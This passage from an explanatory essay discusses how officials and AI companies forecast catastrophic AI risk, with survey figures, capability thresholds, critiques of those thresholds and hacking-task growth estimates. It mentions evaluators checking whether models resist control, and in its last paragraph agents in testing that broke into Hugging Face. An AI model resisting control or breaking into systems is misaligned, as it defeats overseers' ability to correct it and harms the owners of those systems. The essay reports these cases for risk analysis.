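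Officials can also follow early indicators without estimating the probability of catastrophe. These include the length of tasks that AI completes, yearly losses from cybercrime, and evaluators' reports on whether models resist control. Some forecasters publish probabilities for such indicators. In June, Sentinel (2026), a forecasting team that issues bulletins on emerging threats, gave a 65% chance that a model above a certain score on Epoch AI's capabilities index would be publicly available, free of US export controls, before 2027. Forecasts like this resolve within months, so the team can learn from its mistakes.

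A government that has to weigh the danger of AI against something else needs an absolute estimate of the risk, and anyone who takes a side on whether to slow AI down relies on one, stated or not. In LEAP's tenth survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The same panel put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 four percentage points higher in the rapid case. If a catastrophe killed 800 million people, the minimum, those four points would correspond to an average of 32 million deaths. At the 2050 rate, rapid progress would take about 28 years to save that many people from the three diseases. If the experts overstate the risk tenfold, it would take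 under three years. Adding the other benefits they expect, such as longer lives and faster growth, would change the balance again.

### Thresholds that trigger action

AI companies have mostly avoided having to agree on the probability of a disaster by writing rules of the form "if a model can do this, we will apply these safeguards". Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels and OpenAI's "critical" rating work this way. The company has to agree in advance only that a capability would be dangerous. Regulators ask for somewhat more. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to risk modelling, though such modelling is far less developed for AI than in other safety-critical industries.

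Murray and colleagues object that capability thresholds do not measure risk. A company that applies its safeguards cannot tell how much they reduced the danger, or whether they were enough. Testing abilities one at a time can also miss ones that are dangerous only in combination. Murray and colleagues would prefer regulators to set limits on expected harm. But their own estimates are so uncertain that such limits would currently be very hard to enforce, and a crude threshold is probably better than a precise one that people cannot check.

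The more serious objection is that AI can pass a threshold before anyone responds. Most experts in the 2025 biosecurity survey expected AI to match a top team of virologists after 2030, but it had done so by April 2025, before the researchers could publish the forecast. Governments have also acted late. The US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, after the company had released both models. In LEAP's ninth survey, which closed two days before the order, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2028, and 50% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the June order did not count because it came after release.

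A stronger candidate appeared by the end of that month, when Sentinel reported that OpenAI was keeping GPT-5.6 from the public after a demand from the White House. Even if this doesn't meet the survey's exact terms, it shows that a government can intervene before a release, and can do so much sooner than most of the panel thought likely.

A threshold works only if people have time to respond between AI reaching it and AI becoming dangerous. Suppose a company needs a year to build a safeguard, and the danger begins when AI can complete eight-hour hacking tasks. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which is about 5.9-fold growth in a year. At that rate, the company would need to start work when its models can complete tasks of about 80 minutes. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes, and by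 April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least eight hours. An 80-minute threshold would therefore have given the company less than seven months' warning instead of the twelve it needed.

Choosing a threshold thus means forecasting how fast AI will improve, and forecasters have tended to underestimate this. That is an argument for building safeguards earlier than the trend suggests, even though some will turn out to be unnecessary. But a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were still in testing. Companies would need to apply such thresholds to their own use of a model, beginning before they run the tests.
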